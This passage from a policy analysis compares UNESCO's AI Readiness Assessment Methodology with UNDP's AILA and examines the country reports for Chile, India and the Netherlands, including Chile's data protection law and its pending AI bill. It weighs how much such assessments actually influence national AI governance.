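The RAM and AILA differ most in how much attention they give to governments' own use of AI. The RAM touches on this in questions such as those on public purchasing, but AILA devotes a whole pillar to public services and administration. AILA can also give scores, which the RAM doesn't. Digital Watch Observatory's *The Artificial Intelligence Landscape Assessment (AILA)* reports that Montenegro received 2.4 out of 5 as a user of AI, since officials mostly used tools such as ChatGPT individually and the country had no national AI strategy. AILA is more useful to a government that wants to know where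 AI could improve its services, while the RAM is better for one that wants to compare its laws with an agreed ethical standard.

UNDP says that AILA complements the RAM and that the agencies collaborate. For example, UNDP's *BANGLADESH Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025) starts from UNESCO's Recommendation. A single report like this spares a government some duplicate work. But in its general description of AILA, UNDP doesn't explain which assessment a country should do first, or whether it can reuse answers from one in the other.

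AILA may have the same problem with independence. UNDP tells governments that it offers them "both political value and technical insight", and a government looking for political value may not welcome an unflattering report.

UNDP published its review of the first 26 AILAs in July 2026, when 10 more were under way. It argues that much AI arrives through public purchasing, suppliers' platforms and decisions about infrastructure. An assessment of a country that already uses AI should therefore find out which missing conditions are causing problems now, where the country is becoming dependent on others, and what the government needs to steer AI towards public benefit.

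Suppose a supplier adds an AI assistant to software that a ministry's officials use every day. The ministry never decided to adopt AI, so it may not have asked whether the assistant sends confidential documents abroad. The urgent gap is in the contract with the supplier, and it has little to do with how many AI graduates the country has. UNDP's *Seeing Around the Bend* reports that AI is entering institutions in many countries through software platforms and suppliers' tools, so such cases are probably common.

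Officials already have some AI tools on their computers, so assessment can't come before the adoption of those tools. ITWeb Africa's report on Malawi includes the argument that the country should assess its position "before implementing AI-driven solutions", which is sensible advice for a large new government system.

UNDP says that its 26 countries are not a representative sample. It worked where governments asked for an assessment and where its own country programmes gave AI priority, and countries that already use AI a lot may have been more likely to ask. Even so, UNESCO could act on UNDP's argument without rewriting its questionnaire. UNESCO suggests that the National Stakeholder Team include the ministries responsible for AI, education, science, communications and research. The list is open, so a field office could add the finance ministry, the public purchasing office and a large user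 of AI such as the health service or the tax authority.

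## What the country reports found and what governments did next

Chile was the first country to finish its assessment, in 2023, so its report has had the longest time to influence policy. The report's recommendations name the ministries responsible and set deadlines, most of which have passed. Readers can therefore compare UNESCO's advice with what the government did.

### Chile's diagnosis

UNESCO's *Chile Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2023), which Foresight drafted, has three parts. The first describes the country along the five dimensions. The second summarises a consultation held in June and July 2023, in which more than 200 people in six regions and over 100 experts online discussed AI's likely effects on areas such as work, democracy and health. The third lists 20 recommendations.

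Chile began from a good position. Its 2021 national AI policy had 70 priority actions and a public budget of about US$32 million, and it stayed in place through a change of government. Internet connections were fast by world standards, but high-speed fixed networks reached 69.5% in urban areas and only 10.1% in rural ones.

The main legal gap was data protection. Chile's law dated from 1999, and Congress had passed four of the sixty amendments proposed since then. The law's penalties were too low, its consent rules were out of date, it set few limits on how public bodies used personal data, and no single authority enforced it. Foresight cites earlier evaluations that had reached the same conclusion, including one by the Chamber of Deputies in 2016.

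Some other gaps concern AI more directly. No law required anyone to tell people that they were dealing with an AI system, or provided for oversight or compensation when such a system caused harm. No law covered the government's purchases of AI either, though the state purchasing agency had issued guidance in December 2022. Foresight calls this guidance "a binding norm" in one chapter and a guideline in another. A second evaluator would probably have noticed the inconsistency, and ministries need to know whether they must follow the guidance.

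The RAM includes repeated questions about whether policies work, but often nobody had evaluated them. The gender equality policy for science, the plan to close the digital divide and the new purchasing guidance all lacked evaluations, though some were too recent to judge. The 2008 law on access to public information had been evaluated twice, and digital health programmes several times.

### The recommendations

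Foresight's first recommendation was that the government give urgent priority to two bills. In Chile, the president can attach urgency to a bill, which obliges Congress to deal with it within a set time. One bill would replace the old data protection rules and create an agency to enforce the new ones. The other would create a National Cybersecurity Agency with powers over state bodies and private institutions.

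The second recommendation was a specialised body to carry out the government's AI policies, monitor them, check that AI systems comply with existing law and propose better rules. A body that both implements and monitors a policy would judge its own work. Foresight also wanted any AI law to create an independent body to audit compliance, but didn't explain whether this would be the same body. It also left the form open, noting that other countries use agencies, ministries or public-private partnerships.

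Chile's science ministry is solely or jointly responsible for 16 of the 20 recommendations. This makes sense because it leads the country's AI policy, but most of the plan therefore depends on one ministry staying interested. Several recommendations also need money or legal powers that other ministries control.

The priorities given to recommendations are sometimes hard to understand. Foresight found that Chile had no way of tracking whether its AI measures worked, yet gave low priority to the recommendation to create one. It listed ethical rules for public purchasing among ten high-priority recommendations but rated them "medium" in the final table. It gave a "high" rating to a recommendation to simplify permits for data centres to attract investment, while a working group studied the environmental impact of AI. If the government did both at once, it could approve the data centres before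 the group had reported on their energy and water use.

### What Chile enacted

Chile published its new data protection law on 13 December 2024, according to a 2025 working paper by the Observatorio de Consumidores en Políticas Públicas. That was just within the report's 2023–2024 deadline. The law firm CMS describes the law as a comprehensive reform that brings Chile closer to international standards such as the European Union's, with an agency that can investigate and punish violations.

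The agency should have been running by 1 June 2026 and the law in force by 1 December. *La difícil implementación de la ley de protección de datos personales* (Marusic, 2026) reports that the agency was still not in place in August, when associations of large companies called for a delay because of legal uncertainty. In November, Congress approved a postponement to 15 October 2027, according to 24 Horas' *La ley se posterga, pero los riesgos siguen* (2026). The obligations would not change, as Senado de Chile's *Protección de datos personales* (2026) explains, and the delay is meant to give companies and public bodies time to adapt and the agency time to write its rules.

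If Chile repeated the RAM today, the team could report that Congress has passed a modern data protection law, but it would have to add that the agency meant to enforce the law is not yet operating.

The RAM deserves little credit for the law. When Foresight wrote its report, the bill was already in the third constitutional stage, which in Chile comes after both chambers have voted on a text. The report could at most have helped speed up the last steps.

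The cybersecurity bill was at its second stage in Congress. The agency it was meant to create, ANCI, now exists and has published a leaflet on the data protection law, *Los avances que traerá la nueva ley de protección de datos personales* (2025). The report may have helped here as well, but again it supported a proposal that Congress was already considering.

The AI oversight body has made less progress and was still only a proposal in November 2026. In April 2023, two months before the consultation began, members of Congress introduced a bill to regulate AI. More than three years later, a Senate committee unanimously approved the general idea of legislating, according to CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas* (2026). The bill would sort AI systems into four levels of risk, ban social scoring, and create the oversight body to supervise compliance, audit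 high-risk systems and issue fines.

The bill may also change a great deal before it becomes law. President José Antonio Kast's government plans to replace the whole text, which it inherited from Gabriel Boric's. Its science minister, Ximena Lincolao, calls Boric's version "incongruous" and prefers the approaches of the United States and Singapore, according to T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026). Corvalán (2026) reports in *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno* that experts warned the challenge would be to cut bureaucracy without leaving people's rights unprotected. The committee waited for the government's new text but had not received it by the time of the vote.

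Foresight had partly anticipated this. It listed the four-year presidential term as one of nine obstacles to AI policy, because long-term plans have to survive a change of government. It also praised the "remarkable continuity" of Chile's AI strategy across two governments and expected this to help in future, but for the AI bill the warning has proved more useful.

The report would do little to restrain the new government, since both sides can cite it. Boric's supporters can point to the oversight body and the proposed ban on unacceptable uses. Kast's can point to the warning that overregulation makes innovation more expensive, and to the recommendation to try "sandboxes", in which companies test AI systems under a regulator's supervision with some rules relaxed.

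The best evidence that the RAM influenced Chile is a statement by Aisén Etcheverry, Boric's science minister, about the national AI policy. According to UNESCO, she said when presenting the updated policy that it incorporated the RAM's results, which had been key to identifying gaps in governance. The ministry had started updating the policy before the report came out, so the RAM affected its content but did not prompt the update. Etcheverry had an interest in the assessment's success because her ministry had helped to run it, but she was well placed to know what her officials had used, and her statement fits the timing.

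### India and the Netherlands

India's assessment took 18 months and included five consultations in Delhi, Bengaluru, Hyderabad and Guwahati, according to UN India's *From disaster risk to food security, UN presses for people-centred AI*. More than 600 people took part, about twice as many as in Chile, though India's population is some seventy times larger. A few hundred well-chosen people can still provide the problems and arguments that a consultation is meant to collect.

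The choice of host cities probably mattered more. The assessment found that smaller cities lag in awareness of AI and in access to government schemes for computing power, according to Outlook Business' *Tier II and III cities lag in AI awareness*. Three of the four host cities are among the largest in India, so the people with the least access were among the least likely to attend. The assessment's information about their difficulties may have come mostly from others.

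India has strong AI talent and political momentum, but gaps in inclusion, sustainability and the coordination of its rules, according to TelecomLive's *UNESCO flags inclusion, governance gaps in India’s AI readiness*. India governs AI through general laws, sector-specific standards and voluntary guidelines. Participants supported the government's principles-based approach, but asked for a clearer review of regulatory gaps and better coordination between the central government and the states.

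The support for principles is close to what the head of the IndiaAI Mission already wanted before the assessment ended. The participants may have agreed with him, and the call for a review suggests that they did not simply repeat the government's position. Oddly, though, an assessment designed to find regulatory gaps led to a request for a review of them. The RAM's questions about the law are general, and India has so many sectoral rules that somebody probably needs to go through them one by one.

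Two of the recommendations are more concrete: regular, mandatory AI training for public officials, and a national platform to help workers whose jobs AI disrupts. Outlook Business' *AI Report Flags Job Disruption Risks, Recommends National Workforce Transition Platform* takes its title from the second. It will be fairly easy to check whether the government introduces either, but the report is less than a year old, so it is too early to judge.

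The Netherlands was the first country in Europe to complete a report. Its ministries of education and the interior commissioned the work from TNO Vector, part of the Dutch research organisation TNO. TNO Vector's *The Netherlands scores well on UNESCO recommendation for ethical use of AI* attributes the country's leading role to strong legislation and transparency, and credits a central register of the algorithms used in government with strengthening public trust.

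A register is a sensible way to address the RAM's question about whether the government tells people when AI makes decisions about them. But it informs only people who know it exists and look something up, so it does less than a notice on the decision itself. To establish the claim about trust, one would need to know whether people who have heard of the register trust the government more, and whether they already did before they heard of it. The interior ministry runs the register and was one of TNO's two clients, which is another reason to ask for that evidence.

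The Dutch case also suggests that the RAM is less useful to a country with well-developed laws. Much of the relevant legislation comes from the European Union, which would have required it without any assessment. UNESCO's questionnaire can show that the laws exist, but such a government mainly needs to know whether officials and companies obey them.

### Ethics or general development?

In its submission to the UN commission on science and technology, UNESCO gives examples of gaps that countries have found through the RAM. These include weak data sharing between ministries in Chile, a 15% rate of basic digital skills in South Africa, and research spending of 0.2% of GDP in Indonesia. In Kenya, the submission puts internet access at 17% in rural areas and 44% in urban areas.

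Indonesia's research spending figure has the least to do with ethics. The country would spend the same amount, and probably get the same advice to spend more, if UNESCO had never written the Recommendation. A larger research budget might fund better surveillance as easily as work on AI safety or bias.

Kenya's figures are more relevant because of the difference between them. If the government moves a public service online and uses AI to run it, people in the countryside will find it harder to use, which is a question of fairness. The solution is still mostly cables, masts and cheaper data, which a telecommunications ministry would want regardless of AI. South Africa's figure on digital skills is similar, because people with few of these skills will struggle to challenge an automated decision but also struggle to apply for a job online.

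Data sharing in Chile is the most complicated example, because improving it could make an ethical problem worse. Chilean law has required public bodies to exchange information electronically since 2019, so the weakness is more in practice than in the law. Public bodies can already share personal data without consent if it is not sensitive and falls within their responsibilities, and Foresight found that the law placed too few limits on how they use such data. If ministries became much better at sharing before the data protection agency opened, they could combine more information about each citizen with nobody able to stop misuse. The RAM covers data protection and data sharing under separate headings, so a government that reads only the second could easily miss this risk.

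Chile probably learned little from its figures on research spending, patents and internet speed, which come from the OECD and other existing sources. It learned more from the answers showing that it lacked compensation and duties to inform people, because no international database would have supplied that information.

### How governments present the results

The RAM gives no score for a country or a dimension, but people have reported scores anyway. TNO wrote in a headline that the Netherlands "scores well". This is probably just a figure of speech, but it suggests that the country passed an exam.

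According to press coverage, Bahrain scored 100 per cent in technology adoption and infrastructure. The figure may come from indicators that are themselves percentages, such as the share of people with electricity or with at least 3G coverage, both of which can reach 100 per cent in a small, rich and densely populated country. If that is the source, the figure accurately describes Bahrain's networks but is not a grade for readiness in general. The same dimension also covers participation in international standards and the distance to a data centre, neither of which has an obvious maximum.

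Governments have a strong incentive to publicise a perfect score, and UNESCO has little reason to object because it needs governments to volunteer. UNESCO could prevent most of the confusion by asking countries to name the indicator whenever they quote a percentage.

### Evidence that the assessments change policy

Chile's experience suggests that, before crediting an assessment for a later law, one should check whether work on the law had already begun. *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, praises Cambodia's government for working on a personal data law. If Cambodia passes that law, work on it will have begun before the assessment, as in Chile.

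An assessment can still be useful when it supports an existing bill. UNESCO's backing may make it easier for ministers to pass the law, and they can use the report to show other ministries why the law matters for AI. But this influence is hard to prove, and the people who describe it usually took part in the work. In Chile, the favourable accounts come from UNESCO and the minister. Foresight Consulting, which published seven lessons from the work in July 2024, is well placed to describe the practical difficulties, but it would be judging its own project.

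An outside evaluation would be much more useful. The UN's Joint Inspection Unit reviewed UNESCO's management as a whole in 2026, so its conclusions can't be treated as a verdict on the RAM.

Chile would be the easiest place to start evaluating what the RAM added. Seventeen of the 20 recommendations were due by the end of 2025, and Foresight proposed a compliance report on the government's AI action plan for that year. An evaluator could ask each ministry which recommendations it carried out, and check budgets and bills from before 2023 to see which it had already planned. The recommendations with no earlier history, perhaps including the AI strategies for local governments, would be the best evidence of the RAM's effect.
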